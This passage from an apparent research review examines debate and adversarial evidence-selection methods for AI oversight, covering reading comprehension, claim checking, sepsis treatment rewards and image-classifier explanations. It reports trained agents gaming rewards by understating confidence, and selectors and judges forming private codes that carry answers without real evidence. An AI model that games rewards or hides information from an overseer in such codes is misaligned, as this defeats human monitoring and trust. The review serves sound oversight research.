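Evidence tuned to one judge also persuaded others. Each agent was most convincing to the judge it had targeted, but on RACE the learned agents' sentences led the other judges to pick the supported answer more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% without evidence. People were harder to persuade, siding with the learned agent 42.0% of the time and with the search agent 38.4%, averaged over right and wrong answers. The learned agent did better with people even though both agents had targeted the same judge and the search agent had direct access to it.

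This is probably because search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge for no good reason. A learned agent predicts the judge's reaction best when a sentence has a large effect, and people tend to find those sentences convincing too. Similarly, in the 2026 image experiments, the most exact consultant harmed a frozen judge's performance the most. On DREAM, the two kinds of agent were about equally persuasive to people, perhaps because DREAM has only a fourteenth as much training data.

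### When every answer has an advocate

Perez and colleagues then showed people one sentence from each agent at the same time. Some agents picked the same sentence, so people read an average of 3.3 sentences out of 18.2 on RACE and 2.4 out of 12.2 on DREAM.

One RACE passage says that carelessness causes many big fires, but it also mentions cigarettes, dry grass and hay that catches fire by itself, and each of these matches one of the answers. People who read one agent's sentence chose that agent's answer, while those who read all four sentences chose carelessness, the correct answer.

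| What people read | RACE, correct | DREAM, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Sentences picked by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Competing agents, best kind | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Competing agents, mean of eight kinds | 69.8% | 77.8% |

The fourth row is the most useful comparison. A program chose those sentences by matching words with the question and ignoring the answers, so they weren't selected to support any answer. The best competing agents beat the program by 3.5 points on RACE and 4.7 on DREAM, but they were the best of eight kinds, and a different kind came first on each test. The average agent did no better than the program. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

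The method lets an agent take earlier quotations into account, but in this test the agents couldn't respond to each other because each picked only one sentence, at the same time as the others. Each agent therefore picked the sentence it would have chosen alone, and the only effect of competition was that the reader saw every side.

Across eight kinds of agent and two tests, people who read every side were nearly always within five points of the accuracy they reached with one sentence from the agent defending the right answer. Competition between agents therefore helped readers about as much as a single honest agent did, without their having to know which agent was honest. But the word-matching program helped them about as much without any agents.

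Seeing the evidence for every answer can also protect a model from misleading quotations. In a passage about Yueyang Tower, the agents for two wrong names each found a sentence that convinced the judge, although neither sentence supports its agent's answer. Perez and colleagues report that the judge answered correctly when it read all four agents' sentences, though their caption gives the letter of a wrong answer, presumably by mistake.

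### Longer and harder passages

Perez and colleagues also tested whether the agents could help a judge answer harder questions than those it was trained on. They ran the agents in pairs, each quoting three to six sentences, and averaged the judge's probabilities over all the pairings. In one test, they trained the judge on RACE passages of at most 12 sentences and tested it on passages averaging about 30. In another, they trained it on middle-school questions and tested it on high-school ones.

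| What the judge reads | Long RACE passages | Long DREAM dialogues | High-school RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 40.2% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| Whole passage | 44.1% | 65.0% | 50.7% |
| Random sentences | 44.7% | 48.2% | 47.0% |
| Word-averaging search agents | 50.2% | 64.2% | 50.8% |
| BERT search agents | 49.6% | 68.9% | 53.0% |
| Learned agents | 50.0% | 66.9% | 51.9% |
| Whole passage, judge trained on all of RACE | 60.0% | 71.2% | 63.2% |

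The agents raised accuracy by about six points on long RACE passages, by up to four on DREAM and by about two on high-school questions. The high-school gains came from the types of question that were hardest for the judge when it read the whole passage. On easier questions that mostly required matching words, the agents' sentences lowered the judge's accuracy.

These results show that shortening a text well can help a weak reader, but they don't show that competition was the reason the text was shortened well. The agents that only averaged word meanings did as well as the others on long RACE passages, which suggests that most of the benefit came from finding relevant sentences. The test also didn't include the program that matches sentences with the question. BERT can read at most 512 words or word fragments at once, and the experimenters cut off the end of anything longer, which may have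 put it at a disadvantage on whole passages.

### Checking written claims: a thin record

Before large language models, fact-checking systems usually had a single component that looked for both supporting and refuting evidence. Checking claims such as news reports and rumours nevertheless seems well suited to debate, because it involves weighing the two kinds of evidence against each other. *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* (Soleimani, Monz and Worring, 2019) used one BERT network to find relevant Wikipedia sentences and another to decide whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. On FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, the five top-ranked sentences contained the required evidence for 87.1% of claims. The system scored 69.7 on the main measure, which requires both the right evidence and the right verdict, and came second on the leaderboard.

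One system described in *DeSePtion* (2020) trained its sentence selector by reinforcement learning, with the FEVER score as the reward. The score rewards getting both the verdict and the evidence right, so training did not encourage the selector to mislead, and no opposing agent checked its selections. R2D2, from Hildebrandt and colleagues, had opposing agents, but it checked facts stored as database entries.

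Other systems worked with evidence already divided into two sides. In *News Verification by Exploiting Conflicting Social Viewpoints in Microblogs*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2016) sorted posts about a news story into two conflicting viewpoints. Posts that agreed raised each other's credibility, posts that disagreed lowered it, and the story's score was the average credibility of its posts. The test set had 73 true and 73 fake stories from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, with 49,713 posts about them. Jin and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed earlier ones.

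Kotonya and Toni (2019), in *Gradual Argumentation Evaluation for Stance Aggregation in Automated Fake News Detection*, came closer to the structure of an argument. They treated each reply in a Twitter thread about a rumour as supporting or attacking the post it answers, whether that post is the rumour or another reply. Every post starts with a strength of 0.5. Two supporters with strengths a and b have a combined strength of a + b − ab, and so do two attackers. A post's strength rises by 0.5d if its supporters are stronger than its attackers by d, and falls by 0.5d if its attackers are stronger by d.

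Suppose a rumour has one supporter and two attackers. The attackers' combined strength is 0.75, which is 0.25 more than the supporter's, so the rumour's score falls to 0.375 and the program calls it false. If somebody rebuts each attacker, each attacker's strength falls to 0.25 and their combined strength is about 0.44. The rumour's score then rises to about 0.53 and the program calls it true.

With stance labels from human annotators, this method was right on 74.3% of rumours, compared with 70.8% for an average weighted by each author's follower count. The published percentages imply a total of 144 rumours, so the difference is five rumours. Calling every rumour true would have been right 67.4% of the time. Counting replies to replies as well as direct replies lowered the method's accuracy to 73.6%, so including rebuttals did not help here.

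When a network predicted the stance labels, the method identified only 7.5% to 10.5% of the false rumours. One version scored 71.4%, the same as it would have scored by calling every rumour true. Kotonya and Toni blame the stance classifiers, which were trained on news articles and performed poorly on tweets. They also note that in an echo chamber, many misleading replies may support a false claim. The people replying were not assigned sides or rewarded for persuading a judge, so the results provide little evidence about trained debaters.

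Ma, Gao and Wong (2019), in *Detect rumors on Twitter by promoting information campaigns with generative adversarial learning*, trained a detector against an adversary and reported much better results than existing methods on two Twitter benchmarks. But the adversary generated conflicting posts instead of choosing among real ones. Existing research therefore includes work that uses opposing evidence without agents, and work with an adversary that can invent its evidence, but no clear test of two agents that select real evidence for and against a written claim.

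Claim-checking systems built on language models have since adopted both designs. *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (2024) splits public reports about a claim into two competing parties and compares the quality of their evidence. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) uses the same scoring rule as Kotonya and Toni. In *Debating Truth* (2025), language models debate a claim, and the possible verdicts include one for claims that rest on conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. *ToE* (2026) instead uses a single trained agent that can make up to five searches per claim, including searches for counter-evidence.

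### Opposed selectors for reviews

The best evidence from this period on what an opponent adds to text selection comes from a study of product reviews. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wanted a program that could pick out the words supporting either a positive or a negative reading of the same review.

For the positive label, an honest selector picks words from positive reviews and a rival picks words from negative ones. A judge network sees one selection at a time and learns to tell which selector it came from. Training rewards the honest selector when the judge identifies its words correctly, and the rival when the judge attributes its words to the honest selector. Another two selectors and a judge do the same for the negative label. Once trained, the system can pick evidence for both labels without being told which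 is correct.

The opponent is meant to prevent the selector and judge from developing a private code. A lone selector trained together with its judge could pick a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The judge would then be highly accurate, but the selected "evidence" would mean nothing to a person. An opponent breaks this code because it can pick commas from negative reviews too. Suppose "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the honest selector picks that word, the opponent can copy it in only 5% of negative reviews, so the judge can usually tell the two selectors apart. Chang and colleagues prove that words of this kind are the best choice under simplifying assumptions, including that words occur independently of one another.

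Chang and colleagues compared their adversarial system with a lone selector trained together with its judge, and with separate selectors for each label that were tuned to a fixed judge. On book reviews, 68.7% of the words that the adversarial system picked for the true label matched the reference annotations, compared with 55.1% for the lone selector and 64.5% for the selectors with a fixed judge. On electronics reviews, the figures were 70.0%, 49.7% and 64.1%. But on beer aroma, the adversarial system reached only 50.3%, compared with 70.5% for the lone selector. Chang and colleagues think this is partly because the annotated aroma passages often mixed praise and criticism.

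People also found the adversarial system's selections more persuasive in nearly every category, for false labels as well as true ones. One beer reviewer praised the "frothy light brown head" but complained of a "really light body like water", and either phrase alone gives a clear impression of the whole review. In hotel reviews about cleanliness, the selections persuaded people of the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, though often with words about something other than cleanliness. Competition therefore produced evidence that persuaded people as well as the judge used in training, but it also made wrong labels more convincing.

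The comparison only partly isolates the opponent's effect, because the judges were also trained differently. The fixed judge had learned from whole reviews, while the adversarial system's judge learned from the selections. The judge's training made a large difference in the 2026 image experiments.

### A debate inside a treatment reward

In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) used the judge's verdict to train a separate program that recommends treatments for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. They wanted the program's decisions to be easy to support with evidence. The data came from the hospital records of 18,585 patients. Every four hours, the program receives 44 facts about a patient, such as age, heart rate and temperature, and chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs.

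An ordinary version of the program, called the baseline, earns 15 points if the patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies, with smaller rewards along the way for signs of recovery. The new version's reward at each step is

r = (1 − λ) × r_treatment + λ × r_debate

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the debate. One agent defends the treatment that the new program has chosen, and the other defends the baseline's choice. They take turns revealing facts about the patient until each has revealed three. The judge sees only those six facts and scores both treatments. r_debate is 5 if the new program's treatment scores higher, −5 if it scores lower and 0 if they tie.

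Points from the debate can easily outweigh points for survival. With λ = 0.5, each debate win is worth 2.5 points and the patient's survival is worth 7.5. The average record has 13 steps, so a program that won every debate would collect up to 32.5 points from them. The quality of the treatments therefore depends heavily on what the judge prefers.

A trained network, not a doctor, judged these debates. Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a human judge would always prefer the treatment the clinician had actually given, so they trained the network to pick that treatment over a randomly chosen alternative after seeing six random facts. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they then left it unchanged.

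### Evidence that survives an adversary

Sukovic and Radanovic trained three kinds of evidence agent. The first, an isolated agent, learned without an opponent to make the best case for an assigned treatment. The second learned by debating copies of itself. The third learned against an opponent that received 25 times as much training in each round, so that the agent would always face a strong reply.

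When an agent defended the clinician's treatment and chose all six facts, the judge's accuracy rose from 65% to nearly 90%. All three kinds of agent did about equally well, so the gain came from choosing good evidence and not from the opponent. Because the agents also knew which treatment to defend, the result shows how accurate the judge can be with honest advice, but not whether the judge can tell honest advice from dishonest advice.

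The researchers also compared their results with SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. The six facts that SHAP ranked highest raised the judge's accuracy to only about 70%, which suggests that a fact can strongly affect a treatment program's output but do little to persuade a judge.

The opponent made a large difference in the next test. Sukovic and Radanovic froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The adversary revealed three of the six facts and tried to persuade the judge to prefer the other treatment.

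| Evidence agent | Judge accuracy, agent picks all six facts | Judge accuracy, adversary picks three |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Nearly 90% | 38% |
| Trained in debate, either version | Nearly 90% | About 85% |

The judge was less accurate than a coin toss when the adversary faced the isolated agent, but its accuracy fell by only about five points when the adversary faced the debate-trained agents. The pattern was similar when the judge saw four facts instead of six.

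The isolated agent revealed its three facts first and the adversary then replied to all of them, while the debate-trained agents alternated with their adversaries. In a second version, the isolated agent alternated too and did even worse, but it had been trained to choose all six facts itself. Practice against an opponent therefore probably explains why the debate-trained agents did better, since an agent trained without an opponent has no reason to prefer facts that are hard to answer.

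It is less clear how much of the 85% comes from defending the right treatment, because the debate-trained agents always defended the clinician's treatment in this test. If they had defended the wrong treatment against a new adversary and won nearly as often, the result would show that they were better players, not that honest evidence is harder to refute. The adversaries were also smaller networks than the agents they attacked, so a stronger one might have lowered the 85%.

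All of this evidence was tuned to the same kind of judge. The isolated agent in the main test learned from a version of that judge trained to judge three facts, but no experiment tested the evidence on people or on an independently designed network, so we don't know whether it would persuade a doctor.

### What the verdict did to the treatments

Sukovic and Radanovic could assess the treatments only from past records, so they used weighted importance sampling. This method estimates how a program would have performed by giving more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled what the program would have chosen. As λ increased, the judge preferred the new program's treatments to the baseline's more often, but estimated outcomes worsened by an amount they describe as small. Even at λ = 1, where survival plays no direct part in the reward, the program remained competitive. At that setting,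 it chose the same treatment as the baseline about 35% of the time, compared with 49% at λ = 0.25.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the judge had learned to prefer what clinicians do, so a program rewarded by it was largely learning to imitate people who were trying to keep their patients alive. Sukovic and Radanovic also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This was true for every program, including the baseline, perhaps partly because very sick patients receive unusual doses.

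To test how much the judge lost by seeing only six facts, the researchers trained another judge on all 44 and used its verdicts as the reward. These programs agreed with the clinicians' choices about as often as those trained on debates. Estimated outcomes were also similar, though the full-record judge gained an advantage as λ grew. Six well-chosen facts therefore contained most of the information the judge needed to give a useful reward.

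Sukovic and Radanovic did not train a treatment program on verdicts from the isolated agent's evidence or from random facts, so the opponent's contribution to the treatments is unknown. One-sided evidence might have worked about as well when both treatments were reasonable, or it might have let the program collect reward for bad treatments that were easy to defend. Real doctors would also disagree with one another, as Sukovic and Radanovic point out, and belief bias could affect the doctors' verdicts.

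## Debates used to explain image classifiers

In the sepsis experiment, the facts that most influenced a treatment program did little to persuade the judge. A debate meant to explain a model has to bring out the influential facts, even when they are poor reasons for the model's answer. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cow on a beach "camel" because of the sand. In a debate about what the photograph shows, as in the pixel game on handwritten digits, the honest debater would defend "cow" and point to the horns. A debate about why the classifier gave its label should instead end with "camel", and the sand is the most useful thing either debater can point to.

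A debate meant to explain an image classifier's decision can fail by reaching a different label from the classifier's. It can also reach the same label, such as "camel", but cite features the classifier didn't use, such as the animal's legs. Researchers can count how often the labels match, but they rarely know which features a network actually used, so nearly all the published figures are about labels.

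### Arguing over the classifier's own features

*Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, by Kori, Glocker and Toni of Imperial College London, describes the first such system they know of. They posted the paper in October 2022 and revised it in May 2023. They wanted an alternative to heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the label. A heatmap for a picture of a cat may cover the whole cat without showing which parts also look like a dog to the classifier.

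An image classifier turns a picture into many numbers that describe its features, then turns those numbers into a label. Because these numbers vary continuously, debaters who argued from them directly would have endless possible arguments. The team therefore built a codebook, a fixed list of typical features, and replaced each feature of the picture with the nearest entry. It then trained a second classifier, called the surrogate, to predict the first one's label from codebook entries alone. The surrogate acts as the judge.

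The two players are recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the debate so far. Player 1 supports the classifier's label and player 2 opposes it. In the paper's example, the classifier has labelled a picture "cat". Player 1 picks a feature at the pointed ears, and player 2 answers with the fur, which could belong to a dog. Player 1 then picks the eyes, and player 2 picks the forehead and nose. Unlike the agents in R2D2, each player takes the other's choices into account.

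After each pair of choices, the program hides every other feature and computes

Δ = | p(all features) − p(these two features) |

where p is the surrogate's confidence in the classifier's label. If Δ is no larger than a set threshold, player 1 gains a point and player 2 loses one. Otherwise the reverse happens. Say the surrogate is 90% confident with all the features and the threshold is 10 points. If the ears and fur alone leave it 85% confident, player 1 wins the step, and if they leave it 60% confident, player 2 does. At the end each player names a label, and the program compares both with the surrogate's verdict on all the features that came up. A player whose label matches gains another point at the opponent's expense, unless both match.

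The team hoped player 2 would learn to pick features that the classifier associates with several classes, because these show where the classifier is uncertain. But the scoring doesn't require that. Only two features are visible at each step, so player 2 may win the step by picking one that the classifier hardly uses, which leaves player 1 to sustain the surrogate's confidence with a single feature.

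Training has two stages. First, both players receive player 1's reward and learn to support the classifier's label, so that they can identify the features that matter before they start to disagree. Then they receive opposite rewards. Extra terms in the training objective encourage each player to concentrate on a few features and to choose different ones from its opponent's.

### What the four measures capture

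The team measured how often the debate's outcome matched the true label (completeness) and how often it matched the classifier's label (faithfulness). Faithfulness usually also covers whether the debate's reasons match the classifier's, but this measure leaves that out. Consensus is how often both players end up naming the classifier's label. The split ratio is |z₁| / (|z₁| + |z₂|), where |z₁| and |z₂| are the numbers of distinct features that players 1 and 2 used.

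The table shows selected results from *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, averaged over three runs. SHAPE contains simple geometric figures, and AFHQ contains photographs of animal faces. Each cell lists results for debates of 4, 6 and 10 steps.

| Pictures and classifier | Classifier's accuracy | Completeness | Faithfulness | Consensus | Split ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
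| SHAPE, small network | 0.94 | 0.55, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.55, 0.79, 0.89 | 0.33, 0.64, 0.78 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.98 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.73 | 0.38, 0.49, 0.83 | 0.24, 0.62, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.45, 0.56 |
| AFHQ, ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.76, 0.84, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.30, 0.69, 0.93 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.43 |
| AFHQ, DenseNet-121 | 0.65 | 0.49, 0.54, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.31, 0.40, 0.56 | 0.60, 0.63, 0.68 |

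Short debates were poor explanations by the team's own standard. With four steps on MNIST, the debate disagreed with the classifier more often than not. Ten steps did much better, but each step has two features, so a user would have to study twenty highlighted patches to understand one label. Increasing the debate to twenty steps helped only in some cases. On MNIST, it raised faithfulness from 0.88 to 0.94 with a codebook of 64 features, but only from 0.73 to 0.74 with 128.

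The team treats the similar completeness and faithfulness scores as further evidence that the explanations are faithful. This evidence is weak because the two scores must be close for any accurate classifier. If a classifier is right on 98% of pictures, its labels differ from the true ones on only 2%, so the two scores for the same set of outcomes can't be more than two points apart. The published scores for ten-step debates on MNIST are ten points apart, so they probably come from different pictures or runs, or from different ways of determining the outcome.

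Consensus is supposed to show how certain the classifier is, and the least accurate classifier in the table does have the lowest consensus after ten steps. But consensus on SHAPE rose from 0.33 to 0.78 as the debates got longer, with the same classifier, so a low score can also mean that the debate was too short. A high score is odd in a contest, because it means player 2 ends up naming the label it was supposed to oppose. The rules partly encourage this, since a player who expects to lose the final point can avoid the loss by naming the same label as its opponent. The 2026 image experiments had a similar problem when both debaters could defend the same answer.

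The split ratio doesn't show how often the players disagree. Most values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the team concludes that the players' opinions differ 40% to 60% of the time. But under the team's formula, two players who each use ten features score 0.5 whether their choices are all different or all the same. The team also concludes that the players reach a Nash equilibrium. Training a new opponent against a finished player would test this directly, as Sukovic and Radanovic did with their evidence agents, but the paper reports no such test.

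The paper also doesn't report numbers for any other method of explanation, for random features, or for a single player. The first training stage had already produced two players that both supported the classifier's label, so measuring their faithfulness would have shown what the contest added. The paper does test a version in which the players' final labels did not affect their rewards, and on SHAPE its faithfulness was exactly the same as the original's. This is consistent with the large benefit of precommitment in the pixel game, because the players here never name a label before the evidence appears.

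### Agents that read one feature in opposite ways

Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, used a free argumentative exchange (FAX), in which agents can disagree about whether an argument supports or attacks a claim. Earlier formal models of such exchanges assumed that everyone agrees on this. In the paper's toy example, two people discuss whether to eat at a pizzeria. One objects that it puts pineapple on its pizza, but the other likes pineapple and counts this as a recommendation.

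For pictures, one agent defends the classifier's top label and the other defends the runner-up. Every class has its own codebook and its own agent, and each agent has a private classifier that rates the top label. When an agent receives a new feature z from its opponent, it computes

q(F ∪ {z}) − q(F)

where F is the set of features it has already counted and q is its private confidence in the top label. If the result is negative, it records the feature as an attack, and otherwise as support. An agent arguing for "fox" might offer the pointed ears as evidence against "cat", and its opponent might record them as evidence for "cat". An exchange like that would tell the user that the ears are ambiguous.

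FAX has no judge. The agent defending the top label is rewarded according to its own confidence in that label, while the other agent is penalized in proportion to its own confidence in the same label. Neither reward depends on changing the other agent's confidence. The agents therefore learn to pick features that reinforce their own positions, which differs considerably from debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it.

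Kori and colleagues compared FAX with four standard methods that estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the label. They renamed the measures: "completeness" now means agreement with the classifier, and "correctness" means agreement with the true label. These are the results for properly trained DenseNet-121 classifiers:

| Method | Human faces, agrees with classifier | Human faces, agrees with true label | Animal faces, agrees with classifier | Animal faces, agrees with true label |
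|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| FAX | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The lead in agreement with the classifier is large, but the comparison may not be fair. The paper doesn't explain how a heatmap was turned into a label. A common method is to hide the unimportant parts of the picture and run the classifier again, but classifiers often perform poorly on such pictures. FAX gets its label from a surrogate trained on codebook features to match the classifier.

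The codebooks may also reveal the classifier's label. During training, the program translates each picture's features into the codebook for the class the classifier chose. The surrogate could learn to recognise which codebook a feature comes from and repeat the label, without learning anything about why the classifier chose it. In an exchange, the features come from two codebooks, which still narrows the choice to two labels. This might be why FAX agreed with even an untrained classifier with random weights on 97% of human faces. On animal faces, it agreed with an untrained classifier 72% of the time.

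Another result raises doubts about the surrogate. Kori and colleagues trained some classifiers on data after randomly switching 10% of the labels. The resulting DenseNet classified 61% of human faces correctly, yet its surrogate agreed with the true labels 91% of the time. A surrogate that copies a classifier's mistakes can't be that much more accurate than the classifier. Either it failed to copy many of them, or the two figures were measured against different labels.

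The classifiers with switched labels did produce one consistent pattern. The next table shows how often the two agents ended on the same side.

| Pictures and classifier | Correct labels | 10% of labels switched | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces, DenseNet-121 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Animal faces, ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Human faces, DenseNet-121 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Human faces, ResNet-18 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

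In all four comparisons, switched labels produced higher consensus and a higher "pro persuasion rate", the share of exchanges in which the opponent ends up with the first agent's original view. Kori and colleagues expected this because wrong labels mix the features of different classes, and agents with overlapping features agree more easily. High consensus is therefore a bad sign here, whereas in Visual Debates it was supposed to indicate a clear-cut classifier. They also conclude that agents agree less when the classifier is untrained, but compared with correctly trained classifiers, that holds in only two of the four rows.

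### Letting the exchange decide the label

A surrogate may reach the same label as the classifier in a different way, in which case the debate explains the surrogate rather than the classifier. Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025), who include all three creators of Visual Debates, say in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* that the surrogate limited how faithful those explanations could be. One remedy is to have the agents' exchange produce the label itself.

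Thauvin, Herbin and colleagues had already built a system of this type, called DEBATES, which they described in *Interpretable Image Classification Through an Argumentative Dialog Between Encoders* (2024). One agent compares the new picture with labelled reference pictures and proposes the labels of the five most similar. The other detects attributes, such as a black head, and raises an objection when the new picture differs from a reference picture. The first agent can reject an attribute that none of its similar pictures has. Both agents follow fixed rules, so neither is trained to argue or rewarded for winning.

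A label's score is the number of arguments for it minus the number against it, and the label with the highest score wins. In the paper's simulated dialogue about a seabird, the first agent finds two similar pictures of a Laysan albatross and one of a sooty albatross. The second agent objects that the bird has an orange beak, unlike the Laysan in the reference picture, and the first agent replies that no similar picture shows an orange beak. "Laysan" ends with three arguments for and one against, while "sooty" has one of each.

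On CUB-200, a test with 200 species of bird, DEBATES classified 86.69% of pictures correctly with DINOv2, a strong image encoder. Two well-known transparent classifiers scored 80.1% and 80.2%. But a vote among the five most similar pictures scored 86.65%, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from the encoder, and the dialogue adds perhaps two or three correct answers. With DINO, an older encoder, the dialogue raised accuracy from 68.72% to 70.29% on birds and from 80.92% to 83.67% on flowers, so it seems to help most when the encoder is less reliable. The dialogue leaves part of the decision unexplained, because neither agent gives reasons why two pictures count as similar or why it detected an attribute.

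In OCEAN, the system from Teoh and colleagues, two agents try to agree on a label instead of competing. A network first splits the picture into objects. The agents then take turns choosing an object and naming a label, and the game ends when they name the same label with more than 70% confidence. Both earn reward for confidence in the true label, so they have no reason to oppose each other. The part of each agent that names the label receives only the chosen objects, usually two or three.

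The team tested OCEAN on computer-drawn scenes whose labels follow rules such as "three spheres on the left". Some test sets contain a shortcut, a property that correlates with the label but isn't part of the rule.

| Test pictures | ResNet-18 | Classifier that sees every object | OCEAN | OCEAN's consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven classes, with shortcut | 90.3% | 86.7% | 77.6% | 94.6% |
| Seven classes, no shortcut | 83.5% | 86.7% | 70.2% | 92.7% |
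| Three classes, with shortcut | 93.1% | 86.6% | 78.5% | 97.9% |
| Three classes, no shortcut | 60.9% | 85.6% | 52.6% | 97.1% |
| Multi-dSprites | 83.2% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 95.2% |

OCEAN trails both ordinary classifiers on every set, although Teoh and colleagues call its results competitive. They attribute the gap mainly to the agents seeing only part of the picture. For the poor results without a shortcut, they also blame the network that finds the objects, because it mixes up properties such as colour and shape. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a classifier that used the same kind of object descriptions lost only one point when the shortcut was removed from the three-class pictures, while OCEAN lost 26.

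The fourth row also shows that agreement between the agents is a poor sign of accuracy. They agreed on 97.1% of the pictures but were right on 52.6%. Both had learned from the same rewards, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

Cooperating agents also had an incentive to game the reward. The team tried rewarding each agent for the difference between its own confidence and its partner's confidence one move earlier. If the partner understates its confidence at 20% and the agent then reports 80%, the agent's reward is 0.6. If the partner had honestly reported 70%, the agent's reward would be only 0.1. Agents that take turns can both get larger rewards by understating their confidence early, so the team abandoned this reward.

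*Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) presents a classifier without agents, in which individual data points support their own label and attack the others. The classifier learns these relations and the features together.

### What people made of the explanations

OCEAN is the only one of these systems that its developers tested on people. The papers on Visual Debates, FAX and DEBATES report no user study, although all three present their explanations as meant for people to read. The lack of a study matters most for the two systems with codebooks. Kori, Glocker and Toni call the interpretability of their arguments "somewhat subjective", and different codebook entries can highlight overlapping parts of a picture. In their example, the labels "pointy ears" and "fur" are descriptions for the reader, and the system uses only numbered entries.

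In the OCEAN survey, participants guessed the model's label from an explanation alone, then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on six statements. They guessed right every time with OCEAN. On the two sets of pictures, they were right 92% and 100% of the time with LIME, and 73% and 96% of the time with Grad-CAM. The average rating was 4.5 for OCEAN, 4.0 for LIME and 3.8 for Grad-CAM.

Teoh and colleagues don't give the number of participants, so readers can't tell how much of this is due to chance. They also don't say whether participants saw the label the agent favours, which is included in each OCEAN argument and would have made the guessing task trivial. OCEAN's lead over LIME was much smaller, at 4.3 against 4.2, on the statement most closely related to oversight, that the explanation would help the reader find errors or biases.

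### What a supervisor could use

If the classifier labels the cow on the beach a camel, a perfectly faithful debate also ends with "camel". The debaters are not rewarded for answering "cow", and an opponent who objects that the horns look wrong for a camel will lose if the classifier ignored the horns. Someone who treats the debate as a check on the answer could even become more confident in the mistake, because the label seems to have survived objections. So success in explaining a classifier is not evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that truth wins debates.

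The explanation can still help a person who understands the subject better than the classifier does. Anyone who sees the sand highlighted knows it is a bad reason, and can doubt the classifier's answers on other beach pictures. Similarly, Thauvin and colleagues noticed from the DEBATES dialogues that DINO treated all pictures of a bird held in a hand as similar, whatever the species. They removed reference pictures until such birds no longer came up, 73 in all, which eliminated 13 errors on the test set. That is only about 0.2% of the test pictures, and the gain on new ones might be smaller if the dialogues they read came from the same set. But the correction also applies to future pictures, and a list of accuracy figures would not have suggested it. Conflicts between the agents also exposed mistakes in the data, such as pictures of the yellow-bellied flycatcher without the attribute "yellow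 belly".

The consensus measure in FAX rose every time the training labels were partly wrong, so it might serve as a warning that takes less work to obtain. But its normal level ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so a supervisor would need a comparable classifier trained on clean labels to know what counts as high.

All of this relies on the supervisor recognising a bad reason. That is easy when the reason is sand or hands, but harder when it is a codebook entry that matches no human concept. It may be impossible in the cases scalable oversight is meant for, where the system has information its supervisor lacks. None of these systems guarantees that the features it selects carry information about the label. Separate work on games between provers and verifiers aims to provide that guarantee.

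It may be more useful to have the debaters argue about the model itself. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025) proposes debates in which a proponent argues that a model is biased and an opponent argues that it isn't, with evidence for and against each point. One agent or several can fill the two roles, and a person could join in, although the paper leaves the software for answering a user's questions to future work. An experimenter can check whether a classifier relies on sand by changing the background and seeing whether the label changes. Researchers could therefore test debates by planting a known shortcut in a classifier and counting how often a debate leads people to discover it. Kori and colleagues say they still want to investigate shortcuts with FAX. Some of the scenes used with OCEAN already contain shortcuts, but its developers report no test of whether the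 explanations helped anyone find them.

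## Games with a helpful and a hostile prover: guarantees and their tests

A feature can lead a classifier to the right label without containing any information about that label. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) designed a game to prevent this and proved how well it works under certain assumptions. The design comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak but trusted verifier checks the claims of a strong but untrusted prover. The PSPACE argument for debate comes from the same part of complexity theory. Other teams have built similar games from neural networks, with theorems about ideal play and experiments that show what training produces.

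### How a helper can pass the answer in code

The private code that Chang and colleagues wanted to prevent in product reviews, such as selecting a comma from every positive review, can also arise with photographs. Suppose one network, the selector, picks a small piece of a photograph, and another, the classifier, must decide from that piece alone whether the photograph shows a boat or an island. Sea and sky appear in both kinds, so neither is evidence for either class. But if the selector learns to send sea for every boat and sky for every island, the classifier can be right every time.

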